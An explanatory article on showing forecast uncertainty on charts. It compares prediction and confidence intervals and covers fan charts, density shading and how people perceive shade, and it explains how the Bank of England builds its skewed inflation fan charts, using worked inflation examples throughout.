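# Showing forecast uncertainty with shaded and fading bands, box plots and intervals

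## What does a forecast band show, and how does it differ from a confidence interval?

A forecast band is a shaded area around a line of predicted values on a chart, marking where the actual values may fall. Central banks use these bands for inflation forecasts, and public health dashboards used them for COVID-19 cases in 2020. Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions*, note that people misread the bounds in both official and social media. A chart maker can give the shading a hard edge, build it up in steps, let it fade out, or replace it with a box plot at each date. All of these designs are based on a set of probabilities for a future value.

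Many forecasts are published without a picture of their uncertainty. The St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Personal Consumption Expenditures Inflation Rate* lists three numbers from June 2026: 3.6% inflation for 2026, 2.3% for 2027 and 2.0% for 2028. These are the median projections of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Each is a point forecast, a single predicted value for a date. The list doesn't show how surprising 5% inflation in 2028 would be, and it gives the 2028 figure to one decimal place, like the 2026 figure, even though that forecast is for two years later.

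*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives the example of a sales manager who asks for one target figure for demand. The manager still has to decide how much stock to make, and can lose money on unsold inventory or unmet orders. A single figure doesn't help the manager weigh those two risks. Readers may not notice that a point forecast leaves out the uncertainty. *Anchors aweigh* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England staff paper, showed 300 members of the British public inflation forecasts in several formats and asked how much uncertainty each chart conveyed. For the point forecast, the right answer was "Can't tell". Half of them chose it, and the other half thought the chart showed little uncertainty.

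### From one number to a distribution

A predictive distribution gives the probabilities a forecaster assigns to all possible values at a future date. For a quantity such as inflation, which can take any value on a scale, statisticians draw the distribution as a curve. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them. The height of the curve is the probability density, which is not itself a probability, since the chance that inflation is exactly 2% is zero. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so 5% lies below the 5% quantile and half lies below the median. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches, and each horizon has its own distribution.

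Throughout, we use an invented example in which a forecaster predicts inflation of 2% at every future date. The forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.5 percentage points one quarter ahead. Each further quarter adds an independent shock with the same standard deviation. Variances of independent shocks add, so after h quarters the variance is h × 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5 × √h. The standard deviation therefore doubles to 1 percentage point by the fourth quarter, but doesn't double again, to 2 points, until the sixteenth.

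A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a chosen probability. Its endpoints are two quantiles of the forecast distribution. Chatfield's general formula is the point forecast plus or minus a multiplier times the standard deviation of the forecast error at the horizon being forecast. For a 90% interval and a normal distribution, the multiplier is about 1.64, which leaves 5% of the probability above the interval and 5% below.

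| Quarters ahead | Standard deviation (points) | 90% prediction interval for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2% to 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4% to 3.6% |
| 9 | 1.5 | −0.5% to 4.5% |
| 16 | 2.0 | −1.3% to 5.3% |

The square-root rule is an assumption, though a standard one. It holds for the naïve method, which predicts that the next value will equal the last, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook section *Prediction intervals* explains. According to Chatfield, errors grow with the horizon under nearly all methods because they build up from one period to the next. How fast they grow depends on the method. Under exponential smoothing, which averages the latest observation with the previous forecast, the variance h steps ahead is the one-step variance times 1 + (h − 1)α², where α is the weight on the latest observation. When α is 1, this formula gives the square-root rule. When α is 0.5,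 the standard deviation in the example would be about 1.1 points after sixteen quarters instead of 2.0, and the band would be little more than half as wide.

### The next outcome and the average

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true average of a population. It comes from a procedure that captures that quantity in a stated share of repeated samples. A forecast band is a range for a future value, which Chatfield treats as a random variable at the time of the forecast and therefore uses a different name for its range.

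A forecast band can be much wider than a confidence interval based on the same data. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) uses the example of an imaginary sport in which players slide boulders across ice. A standard boulder travels 100 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. After 1,000 slides, the standard error of the average is 15.3/√1000, or 0.48 metres, so a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 99 to 101 metres. The next slide will land between 70 and 130 metres 95% of the time, a range more than thirty times as wide.

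More data narrows the confidence interval but barely changes the prediction interval. After only 25 slides the confidence interval would be 6 metres either way, compared with 0.95 metres after 1,000. Weisstein points out in *Prediction Interval* that a prediction interval has to cover both the uncertainty about the average and the scatter of the new observation, so its standard deviation is 15.3 × √(1 + 1/n) for n slides. The prediction interval is therefore 30.6 metres either way after 25 slides and still 30.0 after 1,000, because more data doesn't reduce the scatter.

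Hofman and colleagues tested what people conclude from each kind of interval. They told 2,400 people recruited online that they were about to compete against an equally skilled rival for an all-or-nothing prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, with the same scatter as the standard boulder. Some saw a chart comparing the two boulders with 95% confidence intervals, and the others saw it with 95% prediction intervals. All of them then stated the most they would pay for the special boulder and their chance of winning with it.

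The true chance of winning with the rental was 57%. People who saw prediction intervals put it at 67% on average, and people who saw confidence intervals put it at 86%. Those who saw confidence intervals also offered more for the rental, 80 Ice Dollars compared with 50. A player maximising expected winnings would have paid 17.5 (250 times the seven-point gain in the chance of winning). Giving both intervals in the caption under the chart narrowed the gap, but people whose chart showed confidence intervals still offered 72, compared with 54 for those whose chart showed prediction intervals.

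Part of this might come from the axis. The confidence-interval chart zoomed in on 99 to 105 metres, which made a four-metre advantage look huge, while the other chart ran from 70 to 130. A second experiment, again with 2,400 recruits, added a chart with confidence intervals on the wide axis and an animation that flashed individual slides one after another. Offers averaged 88 Ice Dollars for the zoomed confidence intervals, 70 for the same intervals on the wide axis, 52 for prediction intervals and 49 for the animation. So the zoom explains about half of the difference in offers between the confidence-interval and prediction-interval charts, but much less of the difference in what people believed about the slides themselves. When participants sorted 100 balls into bins to show where 100 slides would land, those who had seen confidence intervals on either axis produced a spread of about 11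 metres. The prediction-interval and animation groups produced about 17.5, much closer to the true 15.3.

These experiments had no time axis, and their questions were about single outcomes, which is what a prediction interval is for. Even the better displays left people too optimistic when the advantage was small. A sports scientist who wants to know whether the special boulder is better on average should look at the confidence intervals. But someone reading an inflation forecast is nearly always in the player's position, because 2028 will happen only once and an average over many imaginary 2028s is of little use for setting a wage or a mortgage. Training doesn't seem to prevent the confusion either. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty also overestimated treatment effects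 when a chart showed only the uncertainty about the average. These experts had a more accurate view when the chart showed the uncertainty about both the average and individual outcomes.

Bayesian statisticians use a third kind of range, the credible interval. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in, and update it with the data. CEBM (2019), the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford, stresses that analysts can have different priors, so they can get different credible intervals from the same data. Given the prior and the data, the quantity has a 95% probability of lying inside a 95% credible interval. Most people read a confidence interval the same way, but Karagappa and colleagues warn that this is wrong because the 95% describes the procedure over many samples, not any single interval.

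For someone reading a forecast chart, whether the range is for an average or for the outcome matters far more than whether the method behind it is Bayesian. Bayesian and other methods convey similar information in practice, according to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020). Bayesian methods can also produce a prediction interval, by averaging the forecasts from all parameter values, each weighted by its probability.

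Labels are a poor guide to whether a range is a confidence interval or a prediction interval. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) calls the range around the median forecasts a "confidence interval", but its width comes from the past errors of private and government forecasts, which makes it a prediction interval. McMahon and colleagues write of "confidence bands" in their fan charts, though they correctly told their participants that the bands covered outcomes with a 70% or 90% chance of occurring. Bhatt and colleagues also call the error bar on a prediction of crimes in a city a confidence interval. In *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation*, Mason, Cook and colleagues (2024) blame loose definitions for much of the conflict between experiments on uncertainty displays. A reader who doubts a label can ask whether the range would shrink almost to nothing if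 the forecaster had unlimited data, in which case it is not a range for the outcome.

A correctly labelled interval can still be too narrow. The Free Range Statistics blog post *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of forecast error and notes that standard time series intervals usually account for only one, the random error in individual observations. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval, can then be well below the stated 90%. Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, and the whole inflation example assumes good calibration.

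### One edge, several edges or none

Four kinds of chart can show the same predictive distribution. An interval band shows one prediction interval across all dates as a hard-edged area in a single shade. In the example, it would widen from 1.2–2.8% after one quarter to −1.3–5.3% after sixteen. A fan chart nests several prediction intervals, with the darkest shade near the centre and lighter shades in steps outward. Density shading varies the darkness continuously with the probability density, so the colour fades out without a hard edge. A box plot at each date has a box for the middle half of the distribution, a line for the median and whiskers to stated outer values. If the whiskers span 99% of the distribution, as in McMahon and colleagues' version, the example at four quarters would have a box from 1.3% to 2.7% and whiskers from −0.6% to 4.6%.

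A fan chart is made of nested intervals. The statistician Spiegelhalter describes the Bank of England's as bands of 30%, 60% and 90%, with the last 10% of probability left unassigned. At four quarters in the example, those bands would run from 1.6% to 2.4%, from 1.2% to 2.8%, and from 0.4% to 3.6%. Removing the inner two leaves an interval band, while adding many more makes the steps too fine to see, which is close to density shading. The choice is therefore between one hard edge, several edges and none. An edge gives the reader a specific number, but it may also look like a limit that the outcome cannot cross.

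Which is better depends on the reader's task. The simplest task is to find the most likely value, here 2%. Another is to judge the chance of a range, such as inflation between 1% and 3%, which has a probability of 68% at four quarters and 38% at sixteen. A third is to judge the chance of an extreme, such as inflation above 5%, which has a probability of about 0.14% at four quarters and 6.7% at sixteen.

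A firm might also use the forecast to decide whether to buy insurance. Suppose it would lose £200,000 if inflation sixteen quarters ahead came out above 5%, and can insure against this for £10,000. Ignoring risk aversion, insurance is worth buying if the chance of the loss is greater than 10,000/200,000, or 5%. The forecast chance is 6.7%, so the firm should buy. The 90% band gives the same answer, because 5% of the probability lies above its upper edge and that edge, at 5.3%, is above the 5% inflation threshold. If the premium rises to £20,000, the break-even chance becomes 10% and the firm should decline, even though the band is unchanged and still includes 5% inflation. One edge of a band is enough to make the decision only when the probability beyond it equals the break-even chance.

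Doing well with a chart at one task does not guarantee doing well with it at another. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) asked people to estimate how often a fantasy sports team would score more with a new player than without, and then to decide whether the player was worth the price. Estimates were least biased with quantile dotplots, which showed each distribution as 20 dots, each representing a 5% probability, but people made the best decisions with other displays. For instance, when the distributions were narrow relative to the axis, density curves with no line at the mean led to unbiased choices.

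## How is probability turned into shading, and why does it fade with time?

A density strip is a thin rectangle whose shading shows a probability distribution. The statistician Christopher Jackson introduced it in a 2008 article, "Displaying uncertainty with shading", and wrote free software to draw it. The software's manual, *Density Strips and Other Methods for Compactly Illustrating Distributions* (Jackson, 2025), describes the darkness at each point as proportional to the probability density there.

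To shade a forecast, the chart maker picks a date, computes the density at many closely spaced values, turns each density into a shade, and draws the shades as a vertical strip at that date. Repeating this for every date fills in the band. In the inflation example, the density at a value x is exp(−(x − 2)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation. Four quarters ahead, σ is 1, so the density is 0.40 at 2% inflation, 0.24 at 3%, 0.05 at 4% and 0.004 at 5%. If darkness is proportional to density and the shade at 2% inflation is solid black, the shade is 61% as dark at 3% inflation, 14% as dark at 4% and about 1% as dark at 5%.

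Some forecasts consist of thousands of simulated outcomes instead of a formula. For these, Jackson's software uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each simulated value and adds up the bumps to estimate the density. If the bumps are too wide, the shading extends beyond the real distribution.

Many programs produce the shades by changing the opacity of a single colour. In *Opacity Is Not Just Opacity*, Zhang and Li (2026) write the displayed colour as α × the source colour + (1 − α) × the background colour, where α is the opacity, so α scales the difference between the source colour and its background. Black ink at an opacity of 0.25 on a white page appears as a grey one quarter of the way from white to black. The same ink looks different on a grey page, even at the same opacity.

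### Steps or a smooth fade

A fan chart shades the areas between interval endpoints instead of shading by density, so each band has a single shade even though the density varies within it. In the example, the density at the outer edge of the 90% band is about a third of the density where that band meets the 60% band.

Shading in steps loses this detail, but its edges have a stated probability. In R-bloggers' *Visualization of probabilistic forecasts* (2014), the forecaster Rob Hyndman objects to finely graded fans because nobody can tell what a given dark region refers to. He prefers two intervals, such as 50% and 95%, where the dark area clearly holds half of the probability.

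A smooth fade is more useful when the distribution has an unusual shape. In Hyndman's example, the forecast distribution for a blowfly population splits into two humps after about ten steps. An ordinary 50% interval, from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile, could cover the unlikely gap between the humps, while density shading leaves the gap pale. Hyndman keeps the hard edges but uses highest density regions, which collect the most likely values until they hold 50% of the probability, so they can have two separate parts.

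Chart makers can also get a gradient by laying many translucent intervals on top of one another. In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) filled a 95% confidence interval with solid colour, then added intervals from 95.1% to 99.9%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, to make a soft fringe. Each extra layer of the same opacity adds less darkness than the last. At 30% opacity per layer, one layer gives 30% of full darkness, two give 51% and three give 66%.

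### One scale for the chart or one for each date

Chart-wide scaling gives the darkest colour to the highest density anywhere on the chart, so a forecast fades as its peak density falls. In the example, the peak density is about 0.80 at one quarter, 0.40 at four and 0.20 at sixteen, so the centre of the forecast goes from full darkness to 50% and then to 25%. Date-by-date scaling gives the darkest colour to the peak at each date, so the band still widens but its centre stays equally dark.

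The shading fades because the probabilities at each date add up to 100%. Under chart-wide scaling, every strip therefore contains the same amount of ink, and a wider distribution spreads it more thinly. Date-by-date scaling puts four times as much ink on the strip at sixteen quarters as on the strip at one quarter, although both represent the same total probability.

Chart-wide scaling lets a reader compare dates, because a given shade means the same density everywhere. The chance that inflation lands within a quarter of a point of 2% is 38% at one quarter, 20% at four and 10% at sixteen, and the centre pales in nearly the same proportion. Date-by-date scaling hides this fall, but when the distribution keeps the same shape, as the normal distribution does here, each shade marks the same quantile at every date. The 95% quantile, for example, always has 26% of full darkness. A fan chart's 30%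 band likewise has one shade at all horizons, so adding more bands brings the chart closer to date-by-date shading.

Jackson's software scales the shading of a forecast region across the whole chart by default, but the manual's time series example, which predicts accidental deaths in the US over 36 months, scales it separately for each date.

### Where the shading seems to end

If a reader cannot see any shade below 10% of the darkest, chart-wide scaling makes the band appear to stop where the density falls below 0.08. The probability inside that apparent edge shrinks as the horizon grows.

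| Quarters ahead | Darkness at the centre | Range with visible shade | Probability inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.9% to 3.1% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.2% to 3.8% | 93% |
| 16 | 25% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 82% |

A reader who treats the visible band as the plausible range would see a 97% interval at one quarter and an 82% interval at sixteen. Inflation of 5% would look impossible at sixteen quarters, even though there is a 6.7% chance that it will be higher. On a longer chart, the visible band would widen until about 37 quarters, then narrow and vanish at 100, even though the forecast became steadily less certain. Date-by-date scaling avoids this because the visible band covers 97% of the probability at every date. At sixteen quarters, it runs from −2.3% to 6.3%.

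The apparent edge also depends on the most certain date on the chart. Suppose the forecaster adds an estimate for the current quarter with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The new estimate's peak density is 1.6, so under chart-wide scaling every other date becomes half as dark as before. The visible area at sixteen quarters then contains 50% of the probability instead of 82%, although the forecast for that date hasn't changed.

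The size of the problem depends on the assumed 10% cutoff. If readers could see shades down to 2% of the darkest, the visible area would hold 99% of the probability at one quarter and 98% at sixteen. If they could see nothing below 20%, perhaps on a poor projector, the figures would be 93% and 50%. A chart maker can reduce the loss by darkening the pale shades. Jackson's software has a gamma setting for this, which makes the relation between density and colour nonlinear. Taking the square root of the scaled density would raise the centre at sixteen quarters from 25% to 50% of full darkness, but a shade twice as dark would then mean four times the density.

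### How exactly people read shade

In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked ways of showing numbers by how accurately people read them. *Let's Get Vysical* (2023) lists ten items from that ranking, with position along a common scale first, length third, shading ninth and colour saturation last. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), the ranking largely held when other researchers repeated the experiments online. But shading's low rank had weaker support than the others. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021), McColeman, Yang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no measurements of how well people judge the ratio between two shades, and attributed shading's rank to expert judgement.

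More recent measurements support ranking shading low for reading single values. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 105 people to estimate the value of simple marks on a scale from 0 to 100, with no axes or gridlines. Converted from the log scale used in the analysis, the typical error was about 21 points for the lightness of a patch and 11 for the length of a line. Random answers would have been off by about 27 points. The comparison was somewhat unfair to shade, because a frame around the display helped people judge length, while they saw the range of shades only before the task began. A legend next to a forecast would help more, but without something to compare it with, a reader is unlikely to tell 25% darkness from 35%.

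Shading works better when people need an overall impression. McColeman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people judged averages best from colour, but position was still best for finding the minimum, maximum or range. The traditional ranking did not hold in their own experiment, in which people saw two, four or eight values for three-quarters of a second and then redrew them from memory. So shading may be good at showing roughly where the probability is concentrated, but to find the upper end of a range, a reader needs a line to read against the axis.

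Equal steps of opacity also don't look equal. On a standard scale of perceived lightness, black is 0 and white is 100. If software mixes colours in proportion to physical light, black shading on a white background at opacities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% has lightness values of about 89, 76, 57 and 0. Shading at half opacity looks only a quarter of the way to black. Many programs mix the stored colour numbers instead, whose spacing is closer to human perception, and this gives values of about 77, 53, 27 and 0. The same density settings can make a forecast look much paler in one program than in another.

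Surroundings also affect how light a shade looks. *Perceiving the intensity of light*, a review of vision research, lists several lightness illusions. In simultaneous contrast, a grey looks lighter next to a dark area than next to a light one. Mach bands are thin light and dark stripes that people see where shades change, but that aren't in the image. In a fan chart these effects sharpen the edges between bands, so readers may see contours where the density changes smoothly. A continuous fade can also look stepped if it has too few shades. Jackson's default is 100 shades, but under chart-wide scaling the strip at sixteen quarters uses only the palest 25.

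In a second task, Lee and colleagues asked people whether pairs of patches were the same or different. People noticed small differences in lightness best near white. On a good screen with a white background, readers may therefore see more of the pale tails than the 10% cutoff implies, and have more trouble telling the dark shades near the centre apart.

### Backgrounds, print and overlapping forecasts

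A dark background can reverse how readers interpret a fade. People tend to assume that darker areas stand for larger amounts, and that more opaque areas do too. *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias* (Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss, 2026) explains that these assumptions agree on a white page, where darker colours look more opaque. On a dark page lighter colours look more opaque, and earlier experiments found that this tends to cancel or override the assumption that darker means more. A forecast band on a dark background should therefore be light at the centre and fade into the background at the tails, because a dark centre would make the most likely outcomes look transparent.

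Opacity affects how people read a map even when lightness barely changes. Schoenlein and colleagues showed 95 people maps of made-up animal sightings, with no legend and with all colours at the same nominal lightness. Participants picked the more opaque side as having more sightings at a rate above chance. The study used maps rather than forecasts, but it suggests that readers will interpret a fade even if the chart maker added it for decoration.

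Pale shades are also the first to disappear on cheap printers, photocopies and projectors. Zhang and Li cite the web accessibility guideline that meaningful graphics should have a contrast ratio of at least 3:1 with their background. Black on white reaches that ratio at an opacity of about 42%, if the colours are mixed by their stored numbers. Under chart-wide scaling, even the centre of the example forecast would fall below that level after the fifth quarter. Any band that fades into the page must fall below 3:1 somewhere, so its outer limits need another mark if they matter.

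Fading a single hue keeps the order of the shades visible in greyscale and to most people with colour vision deficiencies. Changing the hue, say from green to red, can hide that order, and *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* notes that hue is poorly suited to ordered quantities.

When two shaded forecasts share the same axes, a reader could mistake the darker overlap for a likely outcome in one of them. Two areas of 50% opacity, for example, are 75% opaque where they overlap. Using different hues helps only if readers can tell them apart once they are mixed. *Color-Name Aware Optimization to Enhance the Perception of Transparent Overlapped Charts* (2024) describes research in which people's accuracy at this task depended on the colour model the software used for mixing. According to Jackson's manual, a plot can generally hold only one shaded survival curve unless the software supports transparency.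 Separate panels with the same axes avoid the mixing.

### What the fading stands for

Paler shading far from the present can have three meanings. It can show low probability density, as in Jackson's method. It can show distance in time, if the chart maker reduces the opacity at each later date. Or it can show low confidence in the forecast, for example because the forecaster doubts the model.

Shading by density and shading by time can differ for the same forecast. If monetary policy kept the standard deviation of inflation from growing beyond 1 point after the fourth quarter, chart-wide density shading would stop fading there, because the distribution would stop spreading. Shading by time would keep fading, suggesting growing uncertainty that the forecaster does not predict. A forecaster can have low confidence in a distribution whether it is narrow or wide, so a single fade cannot show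 both spread and confidence. In the experiments reported in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, people made more cautious decisions both when temperature forecasts were more spread out and when the forecasters were less sure of them.

Some researchers want the noise in a chart to hide conclusions that the data don't support. Mason (2026) calls this "signal suppression" in *Visualising Uncertainty*. Chart-wide scaling similarly makes the central path of a forecast hard to see where it is least reliable. This is reasonable if readers would otherwise treat the path as certain, but it doesn't suit readers who need the outer range, because that range disappears before the centre does.

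### Legends and labelled lines

Readers may not understand what a fade means without an explanation. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* cites a study in which most teachers were confused by blur and shade used to show uncertainty in test scores. The shading either did not change their decisions or made their interpretation worse.

A legend has to state which quantity the shade follows, because the choice makes a large difference to how dark a point looks. Correll and Gleicher, in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, tied transparency to the cumulative distribution, which adds up probability from one end, instead of to the density. For a normal distribution, the shade at the upper edge of a 90% interval has 26% of the peak darkness if it follows the density, 10% if it follows the chance of a more extreme outcome in either direction, and 100% in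 the design with a solid 95% interval.

The legend should also state whether the darkest colour means the same density at every date and, if the shading is cut off, how much probability lies outside it. Jackson's default legend accurately shows density as a share of the maximum, from 0 to 1, but a reader could easily take "0.5" for a 50% probability. A sentence would be clearer for most audiences: "Darker means more likely at that date; nine outcomes in ten should fall between the dotted lines."

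Those dotted lines are the usual compromise between shading and intervals. Jackson's forecast of accidental deaths has a dashed line through the centre and dotted lines around the middle 95% of the distribution. Scientific American describes fan charts as a hybrid for a similar reason, since people can read them by the position of the edges as well as by lightness. In the inflation example, under chart-wide scaling and the 10% cutoff, lines at the 5% and 95% quantiles would fall outside the visible shading after the sixth quarter, so readers could see that the band's apparent edge does not mark the same quantiles throughout.

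Lines drawn over the shading partly undo the effect of the fade, because a dotted line may look like a limit, though a softer one than the edge of a solid block. According to Abel (2015) in *fanplot*, shading is supposed to draw attention to the whole distribution and away from a single central value, so a strong central line works against it. A chart maker can omit the central line or make it thin, and label only the outer pair of lines.

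For a general forecast chart, date-by-date shading with two labelled lines is the safer choice. The widening band already shows growing uncertainty through position, which people read more precisely than shade. Chart-wide scaling is worth its added drawbacks when readers mainly want to know how much less the forecaster knows about later dates than about earlier ones.

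## How does a central bank construct a fan chart?

The Bank of England published its first fan chart in its quarterly Inflation Report in February 1996, replacing an interval band it had drawn since 1993. That band extended above and below the central path by the average absolute error of the Bank's inflation forecasts over the previous ten years. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis recalled in *Contribution to Panel Discussion* (2007) that governments had published the same measure as a number since 1979, after the Industry Act 1975 required a margin of error with every official forecast.

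If errors follow a normal distribution, a band extending one average absolute error either side of the forecast holds only 57% of outcomes, because the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations. In the inflation example, where the standard deviation four quarters ahead is 1 percentage point, the band would run from 1.2% to 2.8%.

Readers still often took its edges for upper and lower bounds, according to three of the Bank's economists, Britton, Fisher and Whitley, in *The Inflation Report projections* (1998). The economists also thought readers gave too much weight to small changes in the central line because it looked precise. Officials inside the Bank spent at least as much time discussing how the central projection might be wrong as fine-tuning it, but the old chart could not show that part of the discussion. The Bank hoped a fan would move attention from the line to the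 whole distribution.

In the same month, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a British forecasting institute, began to publish a table showing the chance that inflation would fall in each of several ranges. Readers can find the chance of inflation between, say, 2% and 2.5% directly in such a table, but have to estimate it from the bands of a fan chart.

### Three numbers for each date

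Britton and colleagues wrote that the Bank would ideally run every possible set of assumptions through its model and collect the results. Instead, it assumed a shape for the distribution and chose three numbers to define it: the most likely value, the spread and the skew, or lopsidedness. The Bank set the spread and skew for one and two years ahead and interpolated for the quarters in between.

The Bank of England started with the most likely value of future inflation, called the mode. About a month before publication, the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, met the Bank's staff to agree on the main assumptions. Staff turned these into a path for inflation, which the committee revised over two more meetings. The Bank presented each point on the path as the most likely outcome, though the chance of inflation matching it was small.

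To set the spread, the Bank started from the variance of its forecast errors over the previous ten years. Statistical models have formulas for forecast error, but Wallis points out that practical forecasts combine several models with judgement, so no single formula fits them. Past errors include the forecasters' mistakes as well as shocks to the economy. The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Australia, Canada and Sweden also gauge uncertainty at least partly from past errors, according to *Censored density forecasts*.

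To use this method, a central bank must decide which past errors to include. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request and explains in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that it was using its errors since 2004 and giving those of 2020 less weight. The pandemic errors would have widened every later fan if the Bank had given them full weight. Reducing their weight gives a better picture of an ordinary year, but it also partly assumes that nothing like 2020 will happen again.

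The committee could then widen or narrow the fan if it thought the future more or less uncertain than the past. Bernanke found that it rarely did. It clearly did so in November 2001, when it raised the standard deviation for current-quarter inflation from 0.17 to 0.30 points, a change the Bank attributed to volatile monthly movements in inflation. In *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (2004), Wallis objected that the fan was for the average over three months, which should smooth out much of that volatility.

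### How a risk becomes skew

The committee adjusted the skew more often. Britton and colleagues give an example from 1997, when several British building societies became banks and their members received windfall payments. The Bank's central view was that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year. It thought they were much more likely to spend more than this than less, so the risk to consumer spending was on the upside.

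To put such a risk into the fan, staff changed the assumption, ran the model again and recorded how much the inflation forecast moved. The committee chose a probability weight for the alternative. If the alternative would add 1.6 points to inflation in a year's time and the committee gives it a weight of 20%, it contributes 0.2 × 1.6, or 0.32 points. Staff added up the contributions from all the risks and used the total as the gap between the distribution's mean and its mode. The reasoning is that a probability-weighted average of alternative forecasts estimates the mean, while the central path is the mode.

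The Bank introduced a fan chart for GDP growth in November 1997 and had to base it on the same shocks as the inflation fan. Unexpectedly strong demand usually raises both growth and inflation, so a risk of it skews both fans upward. A jump in world oil prices usually raises inflation and lowers growth, so a risk of one skews the inflation fan upward and the growth fan downward.

Wallis lists 22 one-year-ahead inflation fans from August 1997 to November 2002, of which 13 were skewed upward, four were skewed downward and five were symmetric. The skew was usually slight, with an average gap of 0.075 points between mean and mode. But at a press conference in November 2022, quoted in Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*, Deputy Governor Ramsden said the Bank was using a "historically large skew" to quantify the upside risk to inflation.

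### Two halves of a bell curve

The Bank needed a distribution that could skew in either direction and still be easy to calculate, so it chose the two-piece normal, which joins halves of two bell curves at the mode. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces it to the German psychologist Gustav Fechner, whose book on the subject was published posthumously in 1897.

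Write μ for the mode, σ₁ for the spread below it and σ₂ for the spread above it. The density is

- A × exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ₁²) for values of x below the mode, and
- A × exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ₂²) for values above it,

where A = 2/(√(2π) × (σ₁ + σ₂)).

A forecast might have a mode of 2%, a lower spread (σ₁) of 0.8 points and an upper spread (σ₂) of 1.2. A normal curve with a spread of 0.8 peaks at 0.50 and one with a spread of 1.2 peaks at 0.33, so the two halves don't meet at the mode. Multiplying the left half by 0.8 and the right half by 1.2 brings both peaks to 0.40. Each half had an area of 0.5 before the scaling, so the areas are now 0.4 and 0.6, and inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding 2%. In general, the chance of exceeding the mode is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂).

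The mean is μ + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), which is 2 + 0.80 × 0.4, or about 2.32%. It is 0.32 points above the mode, which is the gap from the 20% risk above. The median, at about 2.25%, lies between the mode and the mean.

We can calculate the chance of inflation above 4% from the ordinary normal table. The threshold is 2 points above the mode, or 2/1.2 = 1.67 upper spreads, and a normal variable is more than 1.67 standard deviations above its mean 4.8% of the time. Multiplying by the scaling factor of 1.2 gives 5.7%. A symmetric distribution with a spread of 1 point would give 2.3%, so this fairly mild skew more than doubles the chance of high inflation without changing the most likely value. The chance of inflation below zero falls from 2.3% to 0.5%, and the overall standard deviation hardly changes, at 1.01 points instead of 1.

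The most likely value, or mode, can therefore mislead when the fan is skewed. Wallis reports the Bank's revised figures for its November 1997 forecast of inflation a year ahead, which had a mode of 2.19%, a mean of 2.72% and a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points. Solving for the two spreads gives about 0.38 points below the mode and 1.05 above. This implies a 73% chance of inflation above the mode and a 56% chance of inflation above the target, which was then 2.5%. Someone who looked only at the mode would have expected inflation below the target.

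The Bank's spreadsheets listed a single uncertainty measure, σ, so anyone rebuilding a fan from them had to calculate σ₁ = σ/√(1 + γ) and σ₂ = σ/√(1 − γ), where γ is a skew parameter between −1 and 1. In the worked example, σ is 0.94 and γ is 0.38. Outside researchers, including Wallis, mistook σ for the standard deviation until the Bank added a note in 2003. The two are equal only when the fan is symmetric, but the error was small in practice.

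### Where the edges go

The Bank then divided each date's distribution into bands, using a rule described by Britton and colleagues. It took two points of equal density, one on each side of the mode, and moved both outward, keeping their densities equal, until 10% of the probability lay between them. This range became the central band, shaded the deepest red. The Bank kept moving the points outward, adding a paler pair of bands for each further 10%, and stopped at 90%, leaving the last 10% white. By 2024 it had reduced these to the 30%, 60% and 90% bands described earlier.

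The Bank made the colours fade with the horizon too in a three-dimensional version of the chart, but not in the ordinary fan.

This rule gives the shortest possible range for each probability. The range is centred on the median, with equal probabilities on either side, only when the fan is symmetric. Wallis objected to the unequal tails of a skewed fan in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (1999) and proposed a fan with equal tails, in which the 90% band runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The table compares the two rules for the worked example.

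| Probability in band | Built outward from the mode | Probability below and above that band | Equal tails around the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.90% to 2.15% | 36% and 54% | 2.13% to 2.38% |
| 30% | 1.69% to 2.46% | 28% and 42% | 1.87% to 2.66% |
| 60% | 1.33% to 3.01% | 16% and 24% | 1.46% to 3.16% |
| 90% | 0.68% to 3.97% | 4% and 6% | 0.77% to 4.08% |

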